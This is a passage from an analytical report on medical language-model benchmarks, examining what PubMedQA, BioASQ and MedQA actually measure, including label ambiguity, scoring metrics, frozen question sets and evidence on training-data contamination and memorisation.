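With only the title, no model did clearly better than always answering "yes", and the general models did much worse. If these models could infer the results from titles, they should have scored higher. Ordinary PubMedQA scores must therefore depend heavily on the abstract, which is good evidence that models use it. GPT-4 scored 39.6% here, compared with a reported 81.2% with the abstract, although the prompts differed.

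The low scores don't prove that titles are useless, however. A sensible response to a research question without any evidence is "maybe", which is seldom the right label. Suppose that a model answers "maybe" to a random half of the questions and gets 11% of them right. To score 39.6% overall, it would need

(39.6 − 0.5 × 11) / 0.5 ≈ 68%

on the other half, well above the 55% for always saying "yes". Xiong and colleagues don't report how often each model chose "maybe", so the size of this effect is unknown.

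They present the results of Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, which have extra training on medical literature, as an advantage of specialised models. But both scores are about what a model would get by nearly always answering "yes". PMC-LLaMA also gained almost nothing from the search results, which suggests it wasn't using them much.

Searching nearly doubled the scores of most of the general models. The search system ranked the source abstract first for 79.6% of the questions. The collection included ordinary PubMed abstracts, which normally state the conclusion, so in most cases the model probably had the authors' answer in its prompt. PubMedQA* with search therefore mainly tests finding the right paper and picking out its conclusion among other passages. GPT-3.5 did well with just the top passage and worse as Xiong and colleagues added more.

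Researchers still use this version. *SEMA-RAG* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating search agents, includes it as a test of finding literature that supports a scientific conclusion. A PubMedQA score of 60% or 70% could be good in one version and poor in the other, so readers need to check whether the model had the abstract, which papers don't always make clear.

### The conclusions are public

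A model can encounter the answer to a MedQA question in training data that contains a copy of the question and answer. With PubMedQA, it can also encounter the answer in text from PubMed, where the hidden conclusions have been available since the papers came out, often under the exact title that serves as the question. So a developer could remove every copy of PubMedQA from the training data and still train the model on the answers.

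This problem has existed since the dataset was introduced. BioBERT, which Jin and colleagues used as their baseline, had already been trained on PubMed abstracts and full-text articles, so its training data probably included many of the hidden conclusions. PubMed is also a standard source of training text, and leaving it out of a medical model's training data would be strange.

A model that has seen a conclusion once among millions may not be able to recall it. The title-only results suggest that the models of 2023 and early 2024 mostly couldn't. Even PMC-LLaMA, a model trained on biomedical papers, did no better than always answering "yes".

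Ordinary PubMedQA provides a much stronger cue for recall, though, because the model sees the abstract up to the conclusion, and language models learn by predicting how a text continues. A model that can't recall a paper from its title may recall the conclusion after reading the rest of the abstract. The best models of 2026 may also remember more than the models Xiong and colleagues tested.

The scores are some evidence against widespread recall. A student who could read the conclusions got 90.4%, so a model that remembered most of them should come close to that, but none of the fourteen models did. They may recall some conclusions, but the effect can't be very large unless they are also bad at turning a conclusion into a label.

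Altering the abstract would be a cleaner test of whether a model reads it. A tester could swap the two figures in the statin study, so that 33% of patients on statins and 16% of the others developed atrial fibrillation, and change "lower" to "higher". A model that reads the abstract should then answer "no", while one that relies on the published conclusion would still answer "yes". Questions from papers published after a model's training ended would also work. Question reconstruction would not, because every question has the same three choices.

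### Why have the scores stopped rising?

Nananukul and Kejriwal's fourteen models scored between 74.8% and 81.6% on PubMedQA, a spread of about 7 points, compared with 27 on MedQA.

| Model | MedQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 94.7% | 81.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.9% | 80.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.9% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94.4% | 76.0% |
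| MedGemma 4B | 85.5% | 74.8% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro has 200 times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B. It scores 27 points higher on MedQA but two points lower on PubMedQA. Across the six providers, the larger model led the smaller one by an average of 1.3 points on PubMedQA and 8.8 on MedQA. With 500 questions, most of the differences in the last column could be due to chance.

PubMedQA can still separate very weak models from the rest. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on it. The two with one billion parameters scored about 60%, and the four with seven or eight billion scored 74% to 77%. Above that size, better models seem to gain very little.

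All twelve of Nananukul and Kejriwal's main models got the same 286 of the 500 questions right and the same 42 wrong. On the remaining 172, which only some models got right, they averaged about 60%. DeepSeek V4 Pro is much stronger than Llama 3.1 8B elsewhere, but it got about 55% of these 172 questions right, compared with about 60% for Llama.

The models also make many of the same mistakes. They average 77.9%, and if their errors were independent, a majority vote of the twelve would be right about 97% of the time. The actual vote scored 82.2%. Something about particular questions leads most models to the same "wrong" answer. Merenda and colleagues saw an extreme case in their set of hard PubMedQA questions, on which o3 did worse than guessing.

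Wrong or doubtful labels are one possible reason. For the question about the Barthel index, all twelve models answered "no", but the label is "yes". Another question asks whether counting ovarian follicles predicts IVF outcomes better than age and a hormone level do. All twelve answered "yes", but the label is "maybe". The models could all be wrong, because they have similar training data and could share a misreading. But the students' 90.4% and 78.0% are a reason to take label problems seriously, since even a reader who could see the conclusion often chose a different label at first.

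The "maybe" class also accounts for part of the shortfall. Both students had a lower macro-F1 than accuracy, a sign that they did worse on the rarer labels. About 55 of the test questions should be labelled "maybe", so a model that never gave this answer but got everything else right would score 89%. Qwen 3.7 Plus missed 92 questions, so even if it missed every "maybe", at least 37 of its errors were on questions labelled "yes" or "no". It may have answered some of those with "maybe".

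*DocTalk* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 93.1% when the task was restricted to yes and no. If the model did as well on the yes and no questions in the full test but got every "maybe" wrong, it would score 0.931 × 0.89 ≈ 83%. "Maybe" would then be the largest single cause of the flat scores. However, the 93.1% would be weak evidence for this if the questions came from the artificial part of PubMedQA, which has only yes and no labels, because always answering "yes" scores 92.8% there.

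An older result also points to trouble with "maybe". InstructGPT scored 73.2% on PubMedQA when it answered directly, but an average of 59.9% when Liévin and colleagues had it reason step by step first. They don't explain the fall. A model that writes out its reasoning may mention more of the study's limitations and then answer "maybe" more often. If so, more careful reasoning could lower the score, which might also help explain why stronger models aren't pulling ahead. Developers could easily check this by publishing how often a model answers "maybe" and how often that answer is right.

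PubMedQA scores probably also have a real ceiling, because results don't fully determine conclusions. Two teams with the same numbers could write "seems to reduce" and "may reduce in some patients", and a reader who sees only the numbers can't know which they chose. The models averaged 77.9%, almost the same as the 78.0% scored by the student who worked from the same text. This could be a coincidence, and one student is weak evidence for a ceiling. But doubtful labels, the narrow meaning of "maybe" and the missing conclusion would limit a person as much as a model, and together they could plausibly explain a ceiling in the low 80s. A model that suddenly scored 95% might have become better at interpreting results, but it would be wise to check first whether it had learned the labelling habits or memorised the conclusions.

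### Similar scores can hide different reading skills

These models may differ in how well they use evidence, even though their scores are similar. Zhang and colleagues built a separate test from 81 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. Each of its 920 items pairs a question with one document that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it. They gave models neither document, one or both.

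Llama 3.1 8B and Meditron3-8B, a version of it with medical training, scored less than three points apart on PubMedQA but more than 20 points apart on the new test. With the correct document, Llama scored 70.0% and Meditron3 scored 91.1%. With only the incorrect document, they scored 37.8% and 60.8%. GPT-4o scored 97.5% with the correct document and 64.5% with the incorrect one.

Zhang and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks separate models poorly because they mainly measure knowledge from training. That may be true of MedQA, but PubMedQA supplies the evidence, so the explanation doesn't fit it. A more likely reason is that most PubMedQA abstracts are short and state their results plainly, whereas the new documents average more than 2,300 words.

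The new test has its own problems. The correct answer is "no" for 73.5% of the items, so Llama did worse with the correct document than it would have by always answering "no". The prompt also told models to answer from the document, so a model given an incorrect document could get the mark only by ignoring this instruction. The results with correct documents are therefore easier to interpret. They suggest that two models with nearly the same PubMedQA score can differ by 20 points when the evidence is longer and less tidy.

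## What does BioASQ test?

The full BioASQ competition, held every year, tests whether a system can find published biomedical findings and use them to answer questions. PubMedQA gives a model the one abstract it needs, but a system in BioASQ has to pick out a handful of articles from the tens of millions listed in PubMed. Papers about language models usually report only a score on a fixed set of yes/no questions from past competitions. Even small models can do very well on these questions, while the best systems still miss many of the names that BioASQ's other questions ask for.

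### How experts write the questions

*BioASQ-QA* (Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues, 2023) describes how experts at European universities, hospitals and research institutes write questions about things they need to know in their own work. One question is whether CpG islands, stretches of DNA in which two particular chemical letters often occur side by side, coincide with the points where cells start to copy genes. The expert searches PubMed, selects enough articles to answer the question with confidence, and marks every passage, called a snippet, that answers it fully or in part. The expert then writes the exact answer, here "yes", and the ideal answer, both of which must be based on the snippets rather than the expert's own experience.

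The experts look for questions on which a search finds between 10 and 60 articles. They avoid controversial questions and discard any that the articles can't answer adequately. This probably makes the answer key more reliable, but it also removes questions where studies conflict or hardly exist, which are the ones researchers and doctors most need help with. A good BioASQ score is therefore evidence that a system can find settled facts, but little evidence that it can weigh conflicting studies.

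BioASQ's *Task 14B Guidelines* set out the 2026 timetable. On 18 March the organisers released the first batch of questions. Teams had 24 hours to return up to ten articles and ten snippets for each question (phase A), along with answers based on what their own systems had found (phase A+). The next day the organisers released the experts' articles and snippets, and teams had another 24 hours to answer the same questions using them (phase B). Three more batches followed at two-week intervals. The four batches had 280 questions, down from 340 in 2025 and about 500 a year in earlier rounds.

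### Four types of question

*Overview of BioASQ 2026* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2026) lists the official measure for each type of question. The examples below come from earlier rounds.

| Type | Example | Exact answer | Official measure | Questions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Is miR-21, a small RNA molecule, related to the development of cancer? | Yes | Macro-F1 | 65 |
| Factoid | Which virus is best known for causing infectious mononucleosis? | One name | Mean reciprocal rank | 71 |
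| List | Which human genes are most often linked to craniosynostosis, the early fusion of skull bones? | Several names | F1 | 71 |
| Summary | How does the drug abiraterone work? | None | Experts' grades for the ideal answer | 73 |

On a factoid question, a system may return up to five names in order of confidence. It earns 1 if the first is correct, 1/2 if the second is, 1/3 for the third and so on, and nothing if all five are wrong. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average over all factoid questions. A system that answers the mononucleosis question with "cytomegalovirus" first and "Epstein-Barr virus" second earns 1/2. For a whole batch, BioASQ's *Task 13b* results for 2025 include a system called Fleming-1, which put the right name first on 14 of 26 questions and second on two more. Its score was

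MRR = (14 × 1 + 2 × 1/2 + 10 × 0) / 26 ≈ 0.58

An MRR of 0.58 doesn't mean that 58% of the first answers were right. A system can also gain credit by hedging. One sample factoid question in the guidelines is whether rheumatoid arthritis is more common in men or women. A system that returned both, in either order, would earn at least half the credit.

For an example of macro-F1, take the first batch of 2025, which had 17 yes/no questions, 12 with the answer "yes" and five with "no". Suppose that a system gets 16 right but answers "yes" to one question whose answer is "no". It has then said "yes" 13 times, 12 of them correctly, and "no" four times, always correctly:

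F1 for "yes" = 2 × 12 / (13 + 12) = 0.960

F1 for "no" = 2 × 4 / (4 + 5) ≈ 0.889

macro-F1 = (0.960 + 0.889) / 2 ≈ 0.924

Several systems got this score. A single mistake lowered their scores by almost eight points, so small differences between systems in one batch mean very little.

List questions are the hardest to score fairly, because experts have to decide which entries to include. In the craniosynostosis example from Tsatsaronis and colleagues, the exact answer has six entries. The expert's ideal answer to the same question names five genes, one of which, NELL-1, is not among the six. A system that returned those five genes would get at most four right, for an F1 of at most 2 × 4 / (5 + 6) ≈ 0.73. This is one example from 2013, but it suggests that an F1 of 0.5 on list questions may be better than it looks.

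### Always answering "yes"

"Yes" is the more common answer to BioASQ's yes/no questions, probably because experts tend to ask about links that somebody has found. Until 2017 the official measure for these questions was accuracy, so a system could do well by always answering "yes".

The imbalance between "yes" and "no" answers may have been extreme in some early batches. In the first batch of 2016, according to BioASQ's *Task 4b* results, one system answered 96% of the yes/no questions correctly but had an MRR of only 0.12 on factoids. Another answered 11% of the yes/no questions correctly. The organisers didn't publish separate scores for "yes" and "no" that year, but the most likely explanation is that nearly every answer was "yes".

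In 2018 the organisers made macro-F1 the official measure. The scores below for always answering "yes" come from *Results of the sixth edition of the BioASQ Challenge* (Nentidis, Krithara and colleagues, 2018) and from BioASQ's results pages for Tasks 6b, 7b and 13b.

| Batch | Accuracy of always "yes" | Macro-F1 of always "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, first | 68.8% | 0.41 |
| 2018, fourth | 63.0% | 0.39 |
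| 2019, first | 79.3% | 0.44 |
| 2025, first | 70.6% | 0.41 |
| 2025, second | 58.8% | 0.37 |

In the fourth batch of 2018, 12 of the 15 systems got exactly the score that always answering "yes" would give. The most accurate system got 66.7%, which was one more question right than those 12. The gap in macro-F1 was much clearer, at 0.66 against 0.39. Macro-F1 also ranked the organisers' baseline program above the 12, although the baseline got fewer than half of the questions right. Answering by coin toss would give a macro-F1 of about 0.49, so a score near 0.5 is not evidence of skill.

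At least five of the 12 systems may have answered "yes" as a placeholder rather than to exploit the imbalance. They came from Macquarie University, whose team concentrated on the ideal answers and left the factoid and list questions blank. Faulty software can produce the opposite pattern. In the first batch of 2025, five systems answered "no" to all 17 yes/no questions, but in the second batch the same five got 14 to 16 of 17 right.

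### How much does the experts' evidence help?

In phase B, the system is given the articles and snippets the experts chose, so it doesn't have to find the evidence itself. According to the guidelines, these together contain enough information to work out the exact answer. In 2026, questions had an average of seven to twelve snippets, depending on the batch. The system therefore has to read about a page of relevant text and pull out the answer, which is much closer to the task in PubMedQA.

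The best scores of 2026 show how much this help is worth for each type of question:

| Measure | After the system's own search | With the experts' evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, macro-F1 | 0.94 to 1.00 (mean 0.97) | 1.00 in all four batches |
| Factoid, MRR | 0.40 to 0.53 (mean 0.45) | 0.40 to 0.59 (mean 0.52) |
| List, F1 | 0.23 to 0.48 (mean 0.36) | 0.36 to 0.65 (mean 0.50) |

These are the top scores in each batch, and different systems may have achieved them. The perfect yes/no scores are less impressive than they look, because each batch had only 11 to 21 yes/no questions and dozens of systems competed. A system that is right 90% of the time would answer all 16 questions in a 16-question batch correctly about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶), so at least one of the dozens competing was likely to get a perfect score.

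It is more informative to follow the same system through both phases. Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of BioASQ Tasks 13b and Synergy13 in CLEF2025*, give preliminary results for the second batch of 2025, including these four systems:

| System | Factoid MRR, own search | Factoid MRR, experts' evidence | List F1, own search | List F1, experts' evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
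| UR-IW-5 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Fleming-1 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| UniTor_0 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| dmiip2024_4 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.62 |

The list scores rise for all four, and for two of them they more than double. A missing article can cost a system several items on a list, whereas a single good abstract is often enough for a yes/no question. (Some teams changed their models or prompts between the phases, so the evidence may not account for the whole difference.)

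The search results themselves look poor. BioASQ measures them by mean average precision (MAP), which is highest when a system ranks all the experts' articles at the top. If an expert lists two articles and a system ranks them first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the second, for an average of 0.75. MAP is the mean of this figure over all questions. The best systems of 2026 managed between 0.21 and 0.28, while the best in the first batch of 2025 had 0.42. Nentidis and colleagues suggest that the fall may be due to new experts, who wrote 64% of the 2026 questions and whose habits systems couldn't have learned from earlier rounds. (Their text gives 0.142 as the average top score for 2026, but that is the average for all systems. The top scores in their table average 0.24.)

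A system can have a low MAP even if the evidence it found is relevant. Since 2016 the experts have listed only enough articles to answer the question, so other relevant articles count as errors until an expert approves them. In its first six years, BioASQ also gave some questions to a second expert. The two experts' choices of articles and snippets matched with an F1 below 50%, yet their ideal answers agreed closely. A person would therefore do badly on this measure too. The gains in phase B are better evidence than a low MAP that systems miss material they need.

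All the 2026 figures are preliminary, because the experts later read the systems' answers and revise their own. They add synonyms, which can raise factoid scores, and list items, which can lower list scores. Sometimes a yes/no answer seems to change too. In the preliminary results for the second batch of 2025, 21 systems had perfect yes/no scores in phase B. In the final results none did, and the number of questions with the answer "yes" had dropped from 11 to 10. Evidently one answer had changed from "yes" to "no", and all 21 systems had given the old one. The systems had read the same snippets as the expert, so their agreement is weak evidence about which answer is correct.

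### Did general or specialised systems lead?

Teams used general models such as GPT-5 variants, Gemini and Claude, as well as medical ones such as BioMistral and OpenBioLLM. The 2026 overview by Nentidis and colleagues doesn't link the models to the rankings, so it doesn't show which kind ranked higher.

The 2025 results are mixed. Most teams prompted general models, often several at once, and specialised training was more common in the search stage. UniTor, a team from the University of Rome Tor Vergata, instead trained openly available general models on past BioASQ questions. One of its systems had the best final factoid score in the second batch, an MRR of 0.74. The same system scored 0.35 on that batch's list questions, where the best system scored 0.55. In the first batch, UniTor scored 0.44 on factoids, behind Fleming-1 at 0.58, whose team combined answers from several language models.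 With 26 or 27 factoid questions in a batch, such changes in ranking are to be expected. The scores also reflect whole systems, including their search methods and prompts, so they don't establish which model knows more medicine.

### Can a program grade the summaries?

Experts grade each ideal answer from 1 to 5 on four criteria: whether it is readable, contains all the necessary information, contains only relevant information, and avoids repetition. Each expert grades the answers to their own questions. This is slow, so BioASQ also reports ROUGE, a set of automatic measures of how much wording an answer shares with the expert's answer. ROUGE-2, for example, compares pairs of neighbouring words. BioASQ warns on its results pages that good ROUGE results don't always imply good manual scores.

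The final results for the first batch of 2025 bear this out:

| System | ROUGE-2 F1 | Readability | Necessary information | Relevance | Lack of repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IISR 5th submit | 0.28 | 4.14 | 4.13 | 4.16 | 4.38 |
| UR-IW-1 | 0.23 | 4.47 | 4.58 | 4.18 | 4.44 |
| config-3 | 0.20 | 3.87 | 4.06 | 3.62 | 3.95 |
| deepseek32b-f | 0.18 | 4.11 | 4.53 | 4.19 | 4.44 |
| vllm agents | 0.11 | 3.24 | 3.29 | 3.68 | 4.08 |

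The first system had the highest ROUGE-2 F1 in the batch, but the experts preferred UR-IW-1 on all four points. They also preferred deepseek32b-f to config-3, although deepseek32b-f shared less wording with their own answers. ROUGE did identify the weakest of the five systems. It seems able to detect a very poor summary but not to rank the good ones.

In a 2013 example, one system was asked for the antidote to an overdose of benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. It named flumazenil and warned that the drug can cause seizures, particularly in people who have also taken certain antidepressants. The expert's answer recommended flumazenil for all patients with a suspected overdose and left out the warning. When answers are scored by shared wording, the system gets no credit for the warning and can even lose points for it, although a doctor would want to know about the seizure risk.

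The experts' grades also have limits. Krithara and colleagues observe that experts seem satisfied with imperfect answers as long as the information is there. The best system in one 2013 batch averaged 4.23, and UR-IW-1 averaged 4.42 in 2025. Language models improved far more over that period than this difference suggests, so the scale may leave little room for better systems to score higher, or the experts may have become more demanding.

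### New questions every year

A model whose training ended before March 2026 can't have memorised the questions in the 2026 competition, because nobody had written them yet. Teams also submit their answers before the organisers publish the key. The live rounds therefore control for contamination without a secret test set.

The control covers only the questions, not the facts needed to answer them. An expert can write a new question about mononucleosis in 2026, but its answer has been in textbooks for decades. Because the experts look for questions on which at least ten articles exist, the answer will usually have been in print for some time, and a model may have been trained on it, as with PubMedQA's conclusions. This is not a problem for a test of biomedical knowledge, but it matters if someone presents the score as proof that a system can find and use evidence. In phase A+, a system could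 answer from memory and find supporting articles afterwards.

To separate the two, a tester would have to give the same model the new questions with and without a search. A team from Korea University tried prompts without snippets in 2025, but it merged the answers with those from other prompts, and the overview doesn't report them separately. A tester could also compare a model's scores on old and new questions, but the scores might differ partly because different experts wrote the questions.

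BioASQ's Synergy task comes closer to testing new knowledge. Experts ask about developing topics without knowing whether an answer exists yet, and systems search the current version of PubMed over four rounds, with feedback from the experts after each. In 2026 this produced enough material to answer 61 of 63 new questions. The task also included three questions from earlier years, and for 48 of the 66 in total, at least one system wrote a summary that the expert considered as good as a reference answer. But the task is small and the experts' feedback helps the systems, so the result isn't comparable with an ordinary test score.

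### The frozen copies

Most BioASQ scores in papers about language models come from fixed sets of its questions rather than from the live competition. BLURB, a collection of tests for biomedical language models, uses 140 yes/no questions. MIRAGE, the collection in which Xiong and colleagues tested PubMedQA without its abstracts, also takes only yes/no questions from BioASQ. These fixed sets take few resources to run and let researchers compare models from different years on the same questions.

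Copies of BioASQ that contain only the yes/no questions leave out most of what makes it difficult. Yes/no questions made up only 65 of the 280 questions in 2026, and the best systems already get full marks on them. These copies omit the factoid and list questions, on which the best systems score around 0.5, and the summaries. If a copy supplies the relevant text with each question, systems also don't have to search for it.

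Yes/no scores alone can be misleading. In 2025, a system named after Mistral 7B, a small general model, answered all 17 yes/no questions in the first batch correctly and tied for the best yes/no score in the second. Its MRR on factoid questions in those batches was 0.35 and 0.15, compared with 0.58 and 0.74 for the best systems. Chance also affects scores. A score of 90% on 140 questions has a margin of error of about five points either way.

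A frozen copy also loses the protection that new questions give. After each competition, the organisers add its questions and answers to the training set for the next one. By 2026, that set had grown to 5,729 questions. Krithara and colleagues have also put a version online for anyone to download. A developer who trains a model on the current training set may therefore unintentionally train it on the test questions in an older frozen copy, and nobody could tell from the score.

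## Have the models seen the test questions, and how much does it raise their scores?

Today's models were almost certainly trained on some MedQA questions, because the questions have been online for years. The available measurements suggest that this raises a strong model's score by one or two points, but they are too indirect to rule out a rise of about five.

### Four kinds of exposure

How much a model's score rises depends on what the model saw in training. For the question about the man with painful urination, the exact text together with the answer, for example in a copy of the dataset file, would help most, because a model that had memorized it could answer without any medical knowledge.

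The model may instead have seen the question without the answer, perhaps on a practice site that reveals the answer only after a click. Training on the question alone makes its wording familiar but doesn't show which choice the examiners count as correct.

A model's training data may also include a paraphrase of a test question or an explanation of its answer. A student's revision notes, for example, might say that white blood cells in the urine, a negative culture and a new partner suggest chlamydia. Such notes can help the model as much as the original question, and a search for matching text won't find them. They are also hard to classify as contamination, because a textbook may contain the same sentence and nobody objects to a model learning from textbooks.

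Finally, a developer may train a model on MedQA's training split. This is allowed and doesn't expose the test questions, but the model learns what kinds of questions to expect, which diagnoses are common and how the wrong options are written. Singhal, Tu and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Med-PaLM 2 on several medical datasets, with 37.5% of the data coming from this split, and it scored 85.4%. The version they fine-tuned only on this split scored 86.5%, which is about 14 more correct answers.

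A random split like MedQA's can also leave near-copies of a question in both the training and test sets, even if the makers remove exact duplicates first. Nananukul and Kejriwal found ten pairs of questions with identical stems in the MedBullets benchmark, which shares a source with MedQA.

MedQA's origin makes all four kinds of exposure likely. The questions were already on exam-preparation websites, some with explanations, and the dataset put them, with their answers, in files that anyone can download. A developer who wanted to keep MedQA out of a model's training data would have to remove the dataset, its copies, the original web pages and everything students have written about the questions.

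### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions. Singhal, Tu and colleagues did this for the text used to train PaLM 2, the general model Google built Med-PaLM 2 from. They counted a question as overlapping if the whole question, or at least 512 consecutive characters of it, appeared in any training document. They left out the answer choices because websites order and format these differently. They repeated the search with a threshold of 120 characters and compared Med-PaLM 2's scores on questions with and without overlap.

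| Benchmark | Threshold | Overlapping questions | Score on overlapping questions | Score on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 512 characters | 12 of 1,273 (0.9%) | 91.7% | 85.3% |
| MedQA | 120 characters | 142 of 1,273 (11.2%) | 85.9% | 85.3% |
| PubMedQA | 512 characters | 6 of 500 (1.2%) | 66.7% | 74.1% |
| PubMedQA | 120 characters | 67 of 500 (13.4%) | 73.1% | 74.1% |
| MedMCQA | 512 characters | 893 of 4,183 (21.4%) | 75.0% | 70.5% |
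| MedMCQA | 120 characters | 1,021 of 4,183 (24.4%) | 74.4% | 70.5% |

If a model has seen a share *c* of the questions, and seeing a question adds *d* points to its accuracy on such questions, the overall score rises by

rise = *c* × *d*

For MedQA this gives 0.009 × 6.4 ≈ 0.06 points with the long threshold and 0.112 × 0.6 ≈ 0.07 points with the short one. It gives about one point for MedMCQA, the only one of the three on which the difference between the groups was statistically significant. The 91.7% on MedQA is 11 correct answers out of 12, so one more mistake would have put it below the score on the other questions.

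These figures are probably too low for MedQA. An average MedQA stem has about 700 characters, so a copy must match most of it to reach 512 consecutive characters, and a different line break or unit of temperature could break the match. Many MedMCQA questions are a single short sentence, which counts if the whole sentence matches. Part of the difference between 0.9% and 21.4% may therefore come from the rule rather than from how much of each benchmark was in the training data.

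The 120-character threshold has the opposite problem. A list of normal vital signs can be nearly that long, so some of the 142 matches may be stock phrases from unrelated questions. Mixing them with real copies would hide any benefit the copies gave.

The search also couldn't show which of the matching documents contained the answer. Singhal, Tu and colleagues point out that counting only documents with the answer would lower the overlap rates but might reveal a larger benefit. Their results apply to a model from 2023, and outsiders can't repeat the search for closed models because the developers don't disclose the training data.

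Recent training papers often look for test questions only in the data that their authors added. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a medical search agent on top of Qwen2.5-7B, partly with questions from the training splits of MedQA and MedMCQA. They looked for 8-grams (sequences of eight words) that appeared in both their fine-tuning data and the test questions. They report an overlap of 0.12% for MedQA and 0.24% for PubMedQA, and call anything below 0.3% negligible.

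The 0.12% figure is hard to interpret. Many MedQA questions in both splits contain the eight-word phrase "Which of the following is the most likely", so far more than 0.12% of the test questions should share an 8-gram with the training questions. Chen and colleagues may have excluded stock phrases or counted something other than questions, but they don't explain.

They also searched for pairs of training and test questions with similar meaning, which can catch paraphrases. They found 12 pairs, but eight shared only generic phrases about a patient's age and sex. They removed the other four from the training data, and the results didn't change. This is good evidence that their fine-tuning data was clean. But neither check covers MedQA questions that Qwen2.5-7B may have seen during its main training, before they fine-tuned it.

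### Asking a model to finish the question

Without access to the training data, a tester can only look for signs of memorisation in what the model writes. In their 2023 study of GPT-4, Nori and colleagues used a test called MELD (memorization effects Levenshtein detector). The tester gives the model the first half of a question, asks for the rest, and measures the Levenshtein distance between the model's text and the true second half. This distance is the fewest single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. A near-perfect match on a long clinical story would be strong evidence of memorisation, because a model is very unlikely to guess a patient's exact age, pulse and blood results.

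MELD found no such matches in official USMLE practice material, but a negative result is much weaker evidence than a match. A model may have memorized that a certain pattern of findings goes with choice C without being able to reproduce the question. For this reason, Singhal, Tu and colleagues preferred to search the training data, arguing that tests like MELD can't settle whether a test set is contaminated.

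Nori and colleagues bought the practice questions from one of the organisations that run the USMLE, so these were probably less widely copied than MedQA. Shown five worked examples, GPT-4 scored 81.4% on MedQA and 86.7% on both sets of practice questions, although about one practice question in seven referred to an image it couldn't see. If memorisation had inflated its MedQA score, one would expect it to score higher on MedQA than on the practice questions. But the practice questions may be easier, and GPT-4 may have seen some of them too.

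Nananukul and Kejriwal ran a completion test on current models in 2026. They gave each of their twelve main models 180 questions, 70 of them from MedQA, with the second half of each question removed. One prompt named the dataset and asked for the exact continuation, and the other described the text only as a medical exam question. A model that has memorised the dataset should do better when the prompt names it.

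Naming the dataset in the prompt made almost no difference on average. The mean score on ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording, was 22.4 out of 100 with the name and 22.3 without it. Six models scored significantly higher with the name and four scored significantly lower. The models could rarely recite the questions, as only 10 of 2,160 completions were nearly word for word with the name and 4 of 2,160 without it.

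Asking a model to complete a test question can't distinguish questions it has never seen from questions it has seen but can't recite. *MedFact* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of Chinese medical texts, gave about twenty models the first half of each text, found almost no overlap with the true continuation, and took this as strong evidence that the models had never seen the benchmark. That may well be true of a new dataset, but MedQA produces nearly the same result after six years in public.

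### How much does a completion test miss?

Running such a test on a model that has definitely seen the questions shows how sensitive the test is. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) removed an answer choice from questions in MedQA's training split and checked whether models reproduced it word for word, both before and after fine-tuning on that split.

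Fine-tuning on the test questions raised the share of missing choices that the two models restored by only three to five percentage points. The rate rose from 6.5% to 9.4% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and from 14.2% to 18.8% for gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI. A tester who saw only the 9.4% could not tell that the Llama model had been trained on every question.

The rate before fine-tuning is also ambiguous, because gpt-oss-20B may have seen some of the questions in earlier training, or it may be good at guessing which distractor an examiner would add to three given choices. Li and colleagues describe the restored choices as harmful memorisation, but most of the 18.8% was present before they trained the model on the questions.

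How much a model memorises also depends on how its developers trained it. The published version of PMC-LLaMA 13B restored 17.3% of the choices, while a version that Li and colleagues fine-tuned themselves restored 7.8%. The published version also reproduced 30 consecutive tokens of the original text for 18.2% of the questions, against 3.0% for theirs. The original developers may have repeated the questions more often. (For the abstracts from which PubMedQA comes, such long matches were rare, at about 0.5% even for Meditron, whose developers had trained it on them.)

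Other tests use the probabilities a model assigns to each word. One compares a benchmark in its published order with shuffled versions, because a model trained on the file should assign the published order a higher probability. Nananukul and Kejriwal couldn't use probabilities because the services they used to run the models don't provide them.

### Rebuilding a question from its choices

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested exposure mainly by asking models to reconstruct questions. They gave each model only the four answer choices and the type of exam, and told it to write a minimal question without inventing patient details. The LLM judge then decided whether the model's question tested the same thing as the original.

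Qwen 3.7 Plus rebuilt 26.8% of the 2,576 questions, GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B 9.3%. On MedQA alone, Qwen 3.7 Plus rebuilt 30% and GPT-5.6 Luna 29%. Models that scored higher on the benchmarks also rebuilt more questions, with a correlation of 0.87.

All twelve models also did better on questions they could rebuild:

| Format | Questions the model rebuilt | Other questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
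| Multiple choice | 88.4% | 81.0% | 7.4 points |
| Free response | 62.9% | 48.4% | 14.5 points |

We would expect this pattern if memory were raising the scores, but there are two reasons to expect it even without any memory.

First, a model can sometimes infer the question from the answer choices alone. If the choices are chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis, a model that has learned exam conventions might write "What is the most likely cause of painful urination after unprotected sex?", and the judge would probably accept it. Other sets of choices, such as four unrelated statements about a tooth, suggest no particular question.

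Second, questions that are easy to rebuild may also be easy to answer. Suppose that half the questions cover standard textbook associations. A model answers 92% of these correctly and can rebuild 30% of them, while on the other half it answers 72% correctly and can rebuild 6%. It has never seen any of the questions. Its accuracy on the ones it rebuilds is then

(30 × 92 + 6 × 72) / 36 ≈ 88.7%

and on the rest

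(70 × 92 + 94 × 72) / 164 ≈ 80.5%

With these invented figures, the gap is eight points, slightly more than the real one, even though memory plays no part. The figures also match the models' average accuracy of 82% and average reconstruction rate of 18%. Difficulty alone could therefore produce a gap of this size, although this doesn't rule out memory as a cause of the real one.

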